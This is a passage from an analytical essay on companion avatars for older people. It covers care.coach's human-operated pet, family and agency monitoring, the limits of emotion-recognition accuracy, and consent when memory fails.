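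### Ten women who knew

*Negotiating Relation Work with Telehealth Home Care Companionship Technologies* (Lazar, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) describes another study of the same service, in which researchers gave the tablet to ten women for three months. They told all the women that a human operated the pet and offered to let them tape over the camera. The women were 68 to 89 years old, with an average age of 78, and lived in independent living communities in the Pacific Northwest. Seven had test scores that can indicate mild cognitive impairment.

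*Evaluation of a Digital Companion for Older Adults with Mild Cognitive Impairment* (Demiris, Thompson and colleagues, 2016) reports on the same ten women and adds that video was off unless a participant chose it. The women could also decide whether to share the operators' log with a relative. Only one invited a family member to take part in the study.

Two women withdrew before the midpoint. Demiris and colleagues attribute the withdrawals to trouble with charging and internet connections and, for one woman, a wish for deeper companionship than the pet offered. Privacy may also have played a part. A participant who left early had told the researchers at her first interview that the operators were a threat: "They're in my apartment, my precious, private apartment."

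Several of the women had little patience for the cat. One complained that she was a grown woman and did not want to hear that it had been dreaming about chasing rabbits. They were much more curious about the people operating it. They learned to tell the operators apart, in one case by sense of humour, even though the voice was always the same. One woman would ask questions she knew the operators would not answer, to get through to the one she liked.

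Their main complaint was that the operators learned about them but shared almost nothing in return. One said the exchanges were more like an interview than a conversation, and another decided to stop answering personal questions because nobody answered hers. Taping over the camera did not correct this imbalance, because the operators could still hear each woman's own voice and the moods in it, while she heard a machine's voice.

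Friends usually judge how much to confide by how much the other person confides in return, but users of this service could not do that. Users of a software avatar cannot do it either, because the avatar has no private life to share, though they may resent this less if no person is holding back.

The women also felt obliged to be polite. One recalled that she "was gracious" when the pet started a conversation as she came home after a long day. Others worried about boring the operators, waking them at night or getting them into trouble with the company. This sense of obligation can make a watcher who talks harder to turn away than a camera, because many people will put up with a lot to avoid being rude to someone who asks how they are.

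The two papers give different impressions of how much the women liked the service. Demiris and colleagues report that participants were satisfied overall and enjoyed the interactions. Lazar and colleagues report that most did not want to continue and many were relieved to see the tablet go, though they also expected to miss it. These findings are compatible, since people can enjoy a service and still be glad when it ends. The women had friends and managed well on their own, and Lazar and colleagues accept that more isolated or impaired people might welcome the pet more. One participant did keep it, at a reduced price.

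The study also bears on Arlyn's fear of spoiling the charm. Eight women who knew about the operators talked to the pet for three months, and for some of them the human operator was the best part. None was as impaired as Jim, so the study cannot show how the truth would have affected him. But it is good evidence that the service can work even when users know about the operators.

### Whether a sleeping pet can see

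Sources disagree about whether operators can observe the user while the pet is in sleep mode. Lazar and colleagues write that operators can see and hear the user only while the pet's eyes are open. According to Portacolone and colleagues, the company can program the pet to turn on its sensors now and then even in sleep mode, so a user who puts it to sleep for some peace may still be under observation.

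According to care.coach's *End-User Privacy & Security Policy* of March 2025, the company receives no audio or video while its pet avatar is asleep. But the pet may occasionally wake by itself to see whether the user wants to chat, unless she has asked for privacy or told it never to do so. It snores gently while asleep and makes a sound when it wakes.

The two papers may be describing the same behaviour. In a report on a hospital pilot, care.coach defines a check-in as starting the audio and video stream and visibly waking the pet. This would mean that nobody looks through closed eyes, as Lazar and colleagues say, but also that putting the pet to sleep doesn't stop the checks, as Portacolone and colleagues worry. Operators in the pilot checked on each patient an average of 71.3 times a day, or about once every 20 minutes. Staff had chosen patients who seemed at risk of falls or delirium,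 so people at home may get fewer checks, though Jim got more.

Users can put the pet to sleep or ask it for privacy, but only a request for privacy keeps everyone out. A person with memory problems may not remember the difference. Smiley reports that workers are trained to leave during baths and changes of clothes, but a worker who opens the stream has to see that someone is undressing before looking away.

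The company now tells families far more plainly than users that people are involved. On its home page, care.coach advertises "24/7 Human Check-Ins" and explains that trained "Health Advocates" guide the pet. Its privacy policy for users states that "care.coach" receives the stream, but the section on the avatar does not mention that a person watches it. care.coach's *Terms of Service* (2023) do describe the workers, who must pass a criminal background check and sign confidentiality clauses. However, the company leaves the explanation to somebody else, as it did in 2018, by making the customer responsible for giving the user a copy of these terms or telling her about them.

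### What a watcher can do for someone

Jim's story is also the best argument for having a person operate the avatar. He had complained to Arlyn that his home aide called him a bastard. Arlyn was desperate for help and unsure of his memory, so she gave the aide another chance. Three weeks after Pony arrived, Rochin saw the same aide shouting at Jim to hurry up. Speaking as the dog, he asked her why she was screaming and checked that Jim was all right. He then reported the incident to the company's chief executive, who emailed Arlyn, and Arlyn fired the aide.

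Older people with dementia often struggle to be believed, and here a witness supported a complaint Jim had already made. The witness could also step in at once, whereas a recording helps only if somebody thinks to play it.

Rochin or a colleague once noticed Jim holding on to the furniture as if dizzy, persuaded him to sit down and telephoned his daughter. The care providers Portacolone interviewed said that the pet calmed users at night with words and music, which spared the users' children some late calls. One of the women in the three-month study found it reassuring that her pet asked if things were all right when it heard a strange noise. On the company's website, a director at a senior living community recalls that the avatar raised the alarm when a resident was stuck on the floor.

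A watcher who is looking away can't help. When Jim fell on his way to the bathroom in March 2014, a carer sleeping at the house found him, and Pony woke only when the paramedics arrived. He went to hospital and then to the nursing home he had wanted to avoid.

The statistics for the service are less convincing than the stories. care.coach's *User Guide*, written for staff at care agencies, claims a 79% reduction in emergency room visits and a 74% reduction in falls but doesn't describe a comparison group. It also suggests that agencies enrol anyone who has been to the emergency room three or more times in the past three months. People chosen just after an unusually bad period tend to improve even without help, so some of the 79% reduction could have happened without the pet.

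The hospital pilot, which Pace University ran with 95 older patients, had a comparison group, and Smiley reports less loneliness, delirium and falling among patients with the avatar. But the researchers assigned patients by unit, so differences between units could explain part of the result. Hospital patients also have nurses nearby to respond to an alert, unlike people who live alone.

Remote watching can also replace visits. Smiley describes a man in Massachusetts whose health provider substituted the tablet for 11 nurse visits a week, which were mostly to make sure he took his medicine. He said the pet's nagging was like having his wife back in the house, and the project's leader thought he loved it. Whether he was better off depends on what else the visits had given him, which a comparison of costs will not show.

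### Sons and daughters

Relatives can get a device into an older person's home by relying on her trust, without tricking her. For *Why older adults and their children disagree about in-home surveillance technology*, Berridge and Wetle (2019) interviewed 18 women who received Meals on Wheels, a food delivery service, and the adult children of ten of them. The women were 77 on average, lived alone and had several chronic illnesses, and two-thirds were on Medicaid.

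Mothers and children gave separate interviews about three technologies: location tracking, motion sensors in the home and a web camera that runs 24 hours a day. The interviewer described each one and asked the participant to explain it back. She then showed cards with words such as "safety", "privacy" and "freedom" and asked how the technology would affect each.

Every mother could explain all three technologies, but all ten children thought their mothers would not understand them. Seven felt it was not important for their mothers to understand fully, and one daughter said her mother did not need the details because they would make the camera "seem too imposing". Nine were confident they could talk their mothers into accepting the technologies, and one said, "I could get her to do anything I wanted."

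The children liked each technology more than their mothers did. When only one member of a pair approved of a device, it was consistently the child. Some children recognized the conflict. One predicted, "My mother would hate that, and I would love it." A son thought that an authority figure could eventually sway his mother, but said that in her position he would find the monitoring excessive.

The study included only ten pairs, and none of them had to live with the devices. Meals on Wheels invited only women who showed no signs of dementia and could manage an hour's interview, so the children's doubts were more mistaken here than they would be in many families. The researchers had also practised their descriptions in pilot interviews, whereas a hurried explanation from a son might well leave his mother confused. The study did not include an avatar, but the children's confidence that they could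 persuade their mothers would very likely apply to one too, since a friendly dog is easier to present as a gift than a camera is. Jim's other daughter presented Pony that way, saying, "Here, Dad, we got you this."

Both sides of the disagreement can be reasonable. *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology* points out that the risks and benefits of monitoring fall differently on parents and children. The daughter worries less, while the mother gives up her privacy and perhaps some say over where she lives. Older people in *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring* (2025) also feared being pressed to move out, and they did not want their families to know when they were "entertaining".

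Adult children can also misread what they see. KFF Health News reports that one daughter thought an app was showing her father's movements until she realised that it was tracking his dog.

Many children are more careful than those in Berridge and Wetle's study. *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies* (2025) interviewed only children about monitoring their parents from afar, and many thought a parent's wishes should come first. One compared constant sharing to a boarding school, "all controlled". Others saw little need for limits between close relatives, even on sensitive images. These are statements about what people would do, and someone who respects a parent's refusal in an interview may feel differently after the parent has a fall.

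### Agencies and public bodies

When a care agency supplies the avatar, monitoring becomes part of how the agency manages its clients. The care.coach guide, which is undated but uses 2025 in an example, is for staff at organisations in the Program of All-Inclusive Care for the Elderly (PACE). These organisations provide medical and social care to frail older Americans so that they can stay out of nursing homes.

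Staff put the tablet where the client spends most of her time, such as next to her recliner, and tell her to keep it plugged in. They can ask the company to have the pet give reminders, coach her on diabetes or heart failure, and give her a monthly depression questionnaire. The system logs her replies to a medication reminder as "Yes", "No", "No Response" or "Unable to Confirm". For more certainty, the agency can order a "supervised" reminder, in which a worker watches her take the pills. Staff can follow her medication, exercise and survey answers on an online dashboard. Blood sugar below 80 or above 350 prompts a phone call to her care team.

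This is surveillance in the strict sense, and much of it is also good care. A client with diabetes would probably want someone to call about dangerous blood sugar. But she may think of the pet mostly as a friend, while the agency may value it for other reasons. In a comment on the company's website, a PACE nurse says the avatar "is used mostly for medication compliance checks".

The agency can also look in directly. Staff or relatives with an account can place a video call to the tablet, and if the client neither accepts nor rejects it, the call connects automatically after ten seconds unless she has set the device to privacy. This is valuable if she is lying on the floor, but if she is just slow to cross the room in her nightgown, up to 19 people could see her. One relative praised the feature because her mother "doesn't have to do a thing", but this also means that a call can connect without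 her mother's consent.

Home care workers are watched too. The care.coach page *Community-Based Organizations* lists "home services confirmation" among the avatar's uses, which suggests that an agency can use it to check whether an aide turned up. Jim's case shows why a family would want that, but an aide who has done nothing wrong may also spend her shift watched by somebody who reports on her.

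Public bodies have also started to use these services. In January 2025 care.coach described a partnership with a state to provide virtual support to people with developmental disabilities who are clients of the state's Department of Developmental Services. It also described coaching programmes deployed with support from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. These are the company's own announcements and include little detail on what data either department receives. Together with Washington's payments for ElliQ, they show that public money is going to both human-operated and AI-run companions.

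Payers want data showing that a service works, but the same data could affect a client's own benefits. An official could decide that she needs fewer hours with an aide if her record shows that she now cooks and dresses without help, or that she is no longer safe at home if it shows that she keeps missing her pills. None of these sources documents such a decision based on an avatar's data, but a client who suspects it could happen has a reason to tell the pet that everything is fine.

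A client should be able to end the arrangement, and care.coach makes this harder than it needs to be. According to the guide, she can ask the avatar to cancel the service, but whoever asks must give the current year as a code, which someone with dementia may not know. Her care team or caregiver must also give final approval, which the company says is to avoid deleting information too early. If she unplugs the tablet, the company first tries to get her to restore the power. If that fails, it alerts her care team, who are instructed to check that the device is plugged in and switched on.

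## Emotional cues: what is inferred, how well, and why it matters

Emotion recognition software turns measurements of a person's face, voice or choice of words into a label such as "sad", which an avatar can respond to, store or send to a relative. A remote operator who hears a client sigh can ask her what is wrong, but software has to identify the sigh as a sign of something before it can prompt the same question.

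### From a voice to a label

EMPATHIC, a European research project, built an animated coach for healthy older people and published an unusually full account of its emotion recognition. According to Torres, Olaso and colleagues, in *The EMPATHIC Project* (2019), the coach was to sense emotion from speech, text, face and gaze, adapt its replies, and nudge users towards a better diet and a more active life. Palmero, deVelasco and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Emotion Expression Recognition in Older Adults Interacting with a Virtual Coach*, describe how the voice and face part worked:

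1. A webcam and a microphone record the user. Software cuts the sound into three-second pieces and finds the face in each video frame.
2. One neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, reduces each piece of sound to about a thousand numbers. Another reduces the face to 256. Other software estimates where the eyes and head are pointing and how they move.
3. A small classifier takes these numbers, known as features, and computes a score for each emotion it has learned.
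4. The scores add up to 100%, and the emotion with the highest score becomes the label.

Suppose a classifier scores a recording as 62% pleased, 30% calm and 8% puzzled. The 62% reflects how the recording compares with the examples the classifier learned from. It can be treated as the probability that the person is pleased only if someone has checked that people with such scores are pleased 62% of the time.

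To infer emotion from words, a system transcribes the speech and then a program judges the transcript. In 2019 EMPATHIC's speech recognition had an error rate of 16% for English and 52% for Norwegian, so the transcripts were unreliable. Speech recognition has improved greatly since then. A current multimodal model, which accepts sound, images and text together, can assign an emotion label directly from a recording. It may also give a reason, such as a trembling voice, but the label can be wrong even when the reason is plausible.

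A classifier also depends on who labelled its training examples. The EMPATHIC researchers recorded 153 people in Spain, France and Norway as they talked to a coach controlled by a hidden researcher. Nine annotators labelled the emotions they heard, and six others labelled the expressions they saw in the muted video, so the labels record the annotators' impressions rather than the participants' own accounts of how they felt.

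The listeners and viewers often disagreed. When Spanish participants sounded pleased, they looked happy only about a fifth of the time.

The best systems matched the listeners' labels about 68% of the time and the viewers' labels about 73% of the time while people were speaking. Random guessing would score 33%, because the researchers had cut each list to three categories. The voice categories were calm, pleased and puzzled, and the face categories were neutral, happy and pensive. The researchers had to drop sadness because only 152 of some 75,700 labelled pieces of speech sounded sad, and the viewers agreed on no sad faces. *The EMPATHIC Project* (Gordeeva, 2021) lists preventing loneliness among the project's aims, yet the classifier that Palmero and colleagues tested could not return the label "sad". Volunteers who chat with a new device for ten minutes are seldom sad, so recordings of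 them are poor data for training software to recognise when someone is having a bad winter alone.

### Expression, emotion, mood and diagnosis

Vendors and researchers often use "emotion" for four different things. If a woman frowns at breakfast, the frown is an expression, and a camera can record it. She may be annoyed for a minute because the toast burned. That annoyance is a felt emotion, and she is the main authority on it. If she has felt low for a few days for no particular reason, that is a mood. If she has been low for at least two weeks and has other symptoms, such as poor sleep and loss of appetite, a doctor may diagnose depression.

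Each of these requires evidence that the one before it does not contain. The frown could mean annoyance, concentration or bright sunlight. EMPATHIC's labels record only the expression, as annotators perceived it. A message telling a daughter that her mother "seems depressed", based on the mother's face and voice, would jump from the first to the last.

### Whether a face shows a feeling

Most of the research concerns the step from expression to felt emotion. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence for what it calls the common view, that people scowl when angry, frown when sad and smile when happy, so an observer can infer the feeling from the face. Inferring anger from a scowl requires that angry people usually scowl, which the paper calls reliability, and that people who are not angry seldom do, which it calls specificity.

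Facial expressions are less reliable signs of emotion than the common view holds. Barrett and colleagues cite an analysis that pooled 47 studies and 3,599 people. On average, the expected expression appeared in 19% of emotional episodes. That is more than chance would produce, but software that relied on the expected expression would miss about four episodes in five. The average correlation between the strength of the expression and the measure of emotion was 0.32, so one accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other.

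Specificity is largely unknown because most studies do not report how often an expression appears without the emotion. The available evidence gives little reason for confidence. In a study of 55 judo fighters who had just won, only eight gave the smile that psychologists associate with real happiness, and all eight were interacting with someone at the time.

People produce the expected facial expressions more consistently when a researcher asks them to pose, but even trained performers vary. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios and found moderate reliability and specificity only for fear, happiness and surprise, not for sadness, which would be the most useful emotion for a home avatar to detect.

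One good reply to this challenge is that Barrett and colleagues tested a short list of stock facial expressions, and real faces may carry more information than those do. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* reports on 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan. Facial movements predicted at least 12 dimensions of what people said they felt. This is strong evidence that faces and feelings are related, which Barrett and colleagues do not deny. But the same study found "massive individual differences" in experience, and a pattern across tens of thousands of reactions may be little help in inferring what one older person feels at home.

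Another reply is that an avatar does not have to rely on the face. In one dataset analysed in *Language measures correlate with other measures used to study emotion*, facial signs of anger, fear and sadness predicted people's own reports less well than their words did, perhaps because people suppress unhappy faces more than unhappy words. This helps a device that holds conversations, but it weakens the case for the camera, since the household gives up a lot of privacy for what may be the less informative signal.

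Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that every measure of emotion, including self-report, rests partly on somebody's judgement. Poor measurement of feelings may therefore explain part of the weak link between faces and feelings. A vendor's claim of 90% accuracy also depends on somebody's judgement, so a buyer should ask whose judgement the software matched 90% of the time.

### Older faces and voices

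*AI revolution in healthcare and medicine and the (re-)emergence of inequalities* cites a test of earlier emotion-detection systems, all of which were least accurate on older adults. One likely cause is a shortage of examples from older people. *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?* (2025) cites a count in which only five of 92 datasets included people aged 65 or over.

Ageing also changes emotional cues. Nazareth, Truong and colleagues (2025) note in *Remembering past emotions* that observers can mistake age-related wrinkles, folds and downturned mouth corners for negative emotion. Palmero and colleagues cite evidence that older people's expressions are less intense in both face and voice. Software might therefore classify an older woman as sad when she is content, or as neutral when she is miserable.

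The topic of conversation can also mislead software about how an older person feels. Nazareth and colleagues visited 17 people aged 66 to 86 at home, talked with them about happy and sad memories, and asked how each memory had felt at the time and how it felt now. The sadness had faded considerably. A widower who describes his wife's funeral to an avatar uses sad words, but he may be enjoying the chance to talk about her.

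*MECO* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most relevant tests because it compared software with older people's own reports. The researchers showed films meant to evoke particular emotions to 42 people in China with an average age of 74, 15 of whom had signs of mild cognitive impairment. The software sorted each few seconds of reaction into one of three categories. It scored about 72% on people whose data it had trained on, using video and a heart monitor, but only about 42% on new people, where guessing would score 33%.

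Even the 72% is an overestimate, because the software had already seen each person watching each film before it was tested. The researchers trained it on the first part of the person's reaction and tested it on the last part. On its first day with a new customer, an avatar would perform closer to the 42%. It could improve if the customer kept telling it how she felt, but few people would put up with that for long.

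Some evidence also indicates that older people are not always harder to read. Fournier, Azzakhnini and colleagues (2026), in *Appraisal Dimensions Generalise Better than Emotion Labels for Cross-Age Affect Recognition*, studied French adults who did memory and attention exercises with an on-screen assistant. Models performed better on the older group, which included people with mild cognitive impairment, than on the young one. The researchers suggest that the older participants expressed themselves more consistently. The shortage of examples therefore seems to be a large part of the problem, and one that developers can fix.

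However, a model that learned emotion labels from older people did no better than chance on young people. The test from young to old was inconclusive, though it matters more for an avatar whose software learned from young people. Models transferred better between age groups when they estimated how a person was judging her situation, such as whether it was pleasant and whether she could cope with it. "She seems unable to cope with this exercise" may also be more useful to a carer than "frustrated". For both emotion labels and these judgments, the models were predicting annotators' ratings, as in EMPATHIC.

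Illness can stop a person's face and voice from showing what they feel. Parkinson's disease often reduces facial movement and makes the voice quiet and flat, so someone can look blank while enjoying themselves. A stroke can leave one side of the mouth drooping. People with mild cognitive impairment often show what Chen and colleagues call facial apathy, in which facial expression is blunted although the body still reacts. Words are not a dependable substitute, because dementia can also impair language, as Vuijk, Klein Brinke and Sharma (2023) point out in *Utilising Emotion Monitoring for Developing Music Interventions for People with Dementia*.

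These conditions are common among the people who receive avatars from care agencies, but researchers tend to exclude people who have them. EMPATHIC recruited healthy volunteers, Nazareth and colleagues excluded people with memory problems, and Chen and colleagues excluded those with severe neurological disorders. Software trained only on healthy faces cannot recognise that a man's blank face is due to Parkinson's, as his daughter can, unless someone supplies that information.

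### Newer models

General-purpose AI models now outscore people on some tests of emotional intelligence. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six language models five standard tests. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the original studies. Reading live signals is harder. *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* (Piterman, Dery and colleagues, 2026) compared three of Google's Gemini models with people on short clips of gestures and voices.

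| Correct answers | People | Gemini Pro 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2 | Gemini Pro 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive gestures | 76% | 64% | 80% | 85% |
| Negative gestures | 77% | 53% | 51% | 59% |
| Positive voices | 45% | 36% | 57% | 53% |
| Negative voices | 46% | 38% | 43% | 44% |

The two newer models recognised emotions in voices about as well as people, who also found this difficult. All three models did much worse than people on negative gestures. They confused sadness with disgust in at least 30% of cases and never recognised the gesture for "hurt". Piterman and colleagues warn that this bias towards positive emotions could lead a system to miss distress. There were only 20 negative gesture clips, so a few difficult ones could explain some of the gap, though people found the negative clips no harder than the positive ones.

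Google has since released newer Gemini models, which probably score higher. Reading faces may already be less of an obstacle. *Multimodal LLM vs. Human-Measured Features for AI Predictions of Autism* cites work in which GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 came close to human performance at recognising facial emotion. But a model that names expressions as well as people do still has the same difficulty people have in inferring what someone feels from their expression.

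Language models have one advantage over the older classifiers. Barrett and colleagues argue that the meaning of a scowl depends on context, and an avatar that has talked with someone for months may have a record that that person's sister died last week. This could make its guesses much better than those of a program that analyses only a face. A convincing test would compare such guesses with older people's own accounts at home over weeks, but none of these evaluations made that comparison.

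### How many alerts would be right

Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when the emotion it is meant to detect is uncommon. Suppose an avatar checks a woman's mood 60 times a day, and she is sad during three of those checks (5%). The software catches 80% of sad moments and wrongly flags 10% of the others. On average, it raises 2.4 correct flags a day (80% of 3) and 5.7 false ones (10% of 57), so about 30% of its flags are correct (2.4 of 8.1).

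These numbers are invented, and they flatter the software by comparison with Chen and colleagues' results for new people. The share of correct flags also depends heavily on how often she is sad, even when the software stays the same:

| Share of checks when she is sad | Correct flags a day | False flags a day | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.6 | 4.8 | 67% |
| 5% | 2.4 | 5.7 | 30% |
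| 1% | 0.5 | 5.9 | 7% |

The software's flags are therefore least reliable for people who are rarely sad. For 80% of flags to be correct for the woman who is sad 5% of the time, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 10% to about 1%.

EMPATHIC's results show the same problem. The recordings contained about 72,000 calm pieces of speech and 3,300 pleased or puzzled ones. The best voice-and-face system mislabelled about 24% of the calm pieces. At that rate, it would produce some 17,500 false labels and about 2,100 correct ones, so at best one in nine of its "pleased" or "puzzled" labels would be right. Palmero and colleagues' headline figure of 68% is still correct, because it weights each category equally, however rare.

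Alerting the daughter only after several bad days, rather than after a single flag, would filter out random errors but not errors caused by the woman's own face. If the software mistakes her downturned mouth for sadness one day, it will probably do so the next, and a week of the same mistake looks like a trend. Comparing her with her own usual score would remove much of this constant error, but it would also make a woman who was already depressed when the avatar arrived look normal.

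### Learning what someone did not say

Emotional data differ from most of what an avatar collects because people do not choose to share them. A woman who tells her avatar "I'm fine" has decided what to disclose. If the software records that her voice was flat, it overrides her decision, and she may never know. Most of us rely on being able to hide our distress, especially from our children.

An older user can't easily opt out of emotion recognition by covering the camera. A filter that hides her face also hides her smile, but Palmero and colleagues found that emotions inferred from the voice alone matched viewers' labels for the face 56% of the time. They present this as a way to keep the system running when a user turns the video off for privacy, but that user might not want it to keep inferring her emotions.

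The same measurements can indicate illness. Depressed people tend to speak more slowly and with longer pauses, and people in the early stages of dementia may struggle to find words or repeat a story. Nazareth and colleagues measured pitch, loudness, speaking rate and pauses to study emotion. A company with years of stored audio could compute the same features to look for either condition without giving anyone a test.

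These clues are easy to misread, since a person may speak slowly because she is tired, has new dentures or is hard of hearing. Chen and colleagues also tried to identify cognitive impairment from their recordings of people watching films. Their software, using video, was right about 60% of the time, less than the roughly 64% it would have scored by calling everyone healthy, since 27 of the 42 participants were. They did not analyse the audio, so the result is not evidence about speech, but it is a reason to be cautious about any product meant to detect dementia from a face.

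Emotional data can also help a company influence the user. Fournier and colleagues cite a study in which older people in care facilities found a robot that responded to emotion more engaging than one that did not. That is welcome if the robot is keeping a lonely man company, but less so if its maker uses the same information to learn which remarks make him feel guilty about ending a conversation. A subscription business has a reason to do this because it benefits from his attachment even if he does not.

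The same goes for purchases. An avatar that estimates mood could offer a more expensive plan when its user sounds loneliest and is least likely to refuse. EMPATHIC's coach already combined emotion sensing with persuasion, though for diet and exercise and in conversations that explored the user's own goals. That is not manipulation, but such a coach would need little technical change to encourage an upgrade instead of a walk, and the user would have trouble noticing the change.

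An avatar may still detect distress that nobody else would notice. Many people who live alone see no one for days, some who are miserable will not say so, and a person with advanced dementia may be unable to. Vuijk and colleagues imagine a system that detects agitation in someone with dementia and plays familiar music, so a carer would not have to check at regular intervals. They say no such system exists yet, and that most emotion-sensing studies take place in laboratories. For someone with nobody to notice her mood, a signal that is right 30% of the time could be worth having if the only consequence is that the avatar asks, "How are you feeling today?"

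How the flag is used therefore matters as much as its accuracy. Answering the avatar's question takes the woman a few seconds, and she can correct the mistake herself. A message to her daughter is harder to take back, and an entry in a care provider's record may last for years. European law defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data such as voice and face, but a record describing her as depressed can do the same damage if the software inferred this from her words.

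### Harm from wrong labels and from right ones

A wrong emotion label harms an older person by replacing her own account of how she feels with a false one. A daughter who reads that her mother is low may worry and start phoning every evening, or a nurse may suggest antidepressants. If the mother protests that she is happy, her family may take the protest as a symptom. Labels that miss distress also do harm. A son who receives a week of "good mood" reports may skip a visit on which he would have found his father in tears.

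A correct label can harm a person by revealing something she wants to keep private or that others could use against her. A woman may want to hide her grief for a friend her children never liked. Whoever pays for a client's care could learn that she is becoming forgetful before she has told her family, and a salesperson could learn when she is easiest to persuade.

More accurate software would reduce the harm from wrong labels but worsen the harm from sharing correct ones. Better training data would help the man with Parkinson's whose avatar keeps reporting him as sad, but the grieving woman would still need her avatar not to tell her children how she feels.

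## Consent when memory fails and other people are recorded

An avatar should be allowed to tell a woman's children how she feels only if she has agreed to it. Ethicists generally count agreement as valid if the person had the relevant information, understood it, chose voluntarily, had the capacity to decide and can still change her mind. Consent is also a legal basis for handling data in Europe, but these conditions matter whatever the law requires. In medicine they mostly apply to single events, such as an operation, and they are much harder to meet for a device that listens all day for years.

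### What she would have to know

A surgeon can tell a patient roughly what an operation will involve, but nobody can tell a new avatar user what she will end up confiding. When she signs, she does not know, for example, that her son will divorce next spring and that she will talk about it every morning. The maker can still describe the microphones and tell her who hears her, who receives the data, what the company keeps and what it infers. Users who were told only that "a team of professionals" powered care.coach's pet did not learn who was listening, which was the fact most likely to change their minds.

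The user also has to understand the information and remember it. *Inclusion of Older Adults in the Research and Design of Digital Technology*, an opinion article by Mannheim, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), states that consent requires people to receive, remember and comprehend information and to appreciate what the decision will mean for them. A surgical patient can safely forget the consent form once the operation is over, but an avatar's user discloses something new every day and can choose what to disclose only if she remembers that the device keeps it.

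An older person who seems not to understand may have been given a poor explanation. Mannheim and colleagues cite evidence that plain language and pictures improve understanding of consent forms, and they recommend repeating an explanation and correcting mistakes. They also cite a study of people aged 70 to 103 in which eyesight and hearing accounted for 93.1% of the age-related variance in intelligence scores. Ageing may damage the senses and the mind together, so better hearing aids would not necessarily raise the scores. An installer who thinks a client is confused should still check that the client heard the explanation.

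A choice is voluntary only if the person can bear the consequences of refusing. An older woman may have to refuse an avatar repeatedly, because a family that accepted her refusal in January can ask again after she falls in June.

A promise that people can withdraw consent is hard to keep. Unplugging the device stops new recordings but does not delete old ones. *MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind* (2026), a paper on a voice companion that helps older people revisit memories, recommends that an edit or deletion apply everywhere the memory is stored. Otherwise, a woman could delete a remark about her son's drinking while the summary "family stress: alcohol" stayed in her log. *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), which reports discussions with members of the public about wellbeing robots, cites an argument that erasure may be impossible once a company has used someone's data to train a model.

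Portacolone and colleagues point out that someone who has become attached to an avatar could be devastated to give it up, for instance because the family can no longer pay. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) therefore includes emotional support for the user among the steps in retiring a robot, along with deleting or archiving the data and the models learned from them. If cancelling means losing what feels like a friend, the user is less free to withdraw than the terms of service suggest.

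### Why one signature is not enough

Suppose a woman agrees to an avatar that chats, reminds her about her pills and tells her daughter about missed doses. In the autumn the maker adds a depression questionnaire. The next year a health plan takes over the bill and asks for monthly reports. By the third winter she can't say what the tablet computer on her sideboard is. Her original consent didn't cover the questionnaire or the reports to the health plan, and she is no longer able to use her right to withdraw.

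Home avatars often gain new features, such as ElliQ's screening for depression and anxiety, and new recipients can start getting the data without any visible change in the home. *Designing Commercial Therapeutic Robots for Privacy Preserving Systems and Ethical Research Practices* (2016) describes a hypothetical 60-year-old woman with early-onset Alzheimer's disease who uses a memory robot in a study supervised by her doctor. When the study ends, she buys the robot and continues the same exercises, but federal health-privacy law no longer protects her data, and information about her condition goes to data brokers.

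A sensible rule would be for the company to ask for consent again when it wants to collect a new kind of data, share data with someone new or use it for a new purpose, and when the user's memory has clearly worsened. Asking once at the start for permission to add anything later would be convenient for the company, but the user would be agreeing to something nobody had described to her. If the company asked about every software update, most people would soon press "yes" without reading.

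People seem to want something like this. Berridge (2024), in *Technologies for Caregiving and Aging in Place*, a lecture by a social work researcher at the University of Washington, gives figures from the survey of 825 Americans on control over monitoring. Being able to pause a device was very or extremely important to 94%, and 76% said the same of occasional reminders about what it collects. For having their main supporter check whether they had changed their mind, the figure was 67%. Berridge also reports the choices of 29 people with mild Alzheimer's disease:

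| What the person wants | Yes | Unsure | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| To know if a technology is monitoring me (one gave no answer) | 27 | 0 | 1 |
| To be able to pause it when I want privacy | 25 | 4 | 0 |
| To stop using it if I become uncomfortable | 26 | 2 | 1 |
| To be asked again in case my feelings change | 21 | 3 | 5 |

Being asked again for consent was the least popular option, and five people did not want it. Repeated questions can be tiresome, and they may be an unwelcome reminder of memory loss for someone with Alzheimer's. A family could begin by finding out how often the person wants to discuss consent.

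### When someone has dementia

Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at the time it is made, so a diagnosis of dementia does not settle whether a person can consent. A man who can no longer manage his bank account may still be able to decide that he doesn't want a camera in his bedroom. He may also be able to choose a talking dog for the kitchen but not to weigh up six years of stored transcripts, so it makes sense to ask him about each separately.

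Capacity to consent can also vary from day to day, or within a day. Infections, poor sleep and some medicines can make a person with dementia much more confused for a while. If the person thinks most clearly after breakfast, an installer who comes at 5 p.m. will learn little about what they want.

Memory tests are a rough guide to whether someone can consent. Mannheim and colleagues note that some people with low scores show adequate understanding when researchers take longer or explain things differently, and that just mentioning cognitive ageing beforehand can lower scores. They cite researchers who would treat a person as competent until shown otherwise. Asking a person to explain the device in their own words takes a few minutes and tests their understanding of it more directly than a memory test does. According to Berridge, people with mild to moderate dementia can express preferences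 and generally want more say than they get.

If an older woman cannot consent even with help, those around her can look for assent, meaning willing agreement from a person who lacks the capacity for full consent. If she greets the avatar and asks it for songs, she is assenting to its company. If she pushes the tablet away or turns it to the wall, she is refusing, and she need not give a reason. Politeness can hide a refusal, since even some of the women in Lazar and colleagues' study put up with the pet out of courtesy.

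A person can assent only to what she can perceive. Stroking a cartoon dog doesn't show that she agrees to a stranger watching through it or a company storing her words. Someone else has to make those decisions for her, preferably by substituted judgment, which means deciding by what she would have wanted, using her past as evidence. A woman who drew the curtains at dusk and kept her diary locked would probably not have wanted her son to receive summaries of her conversations, however useful he finds them.

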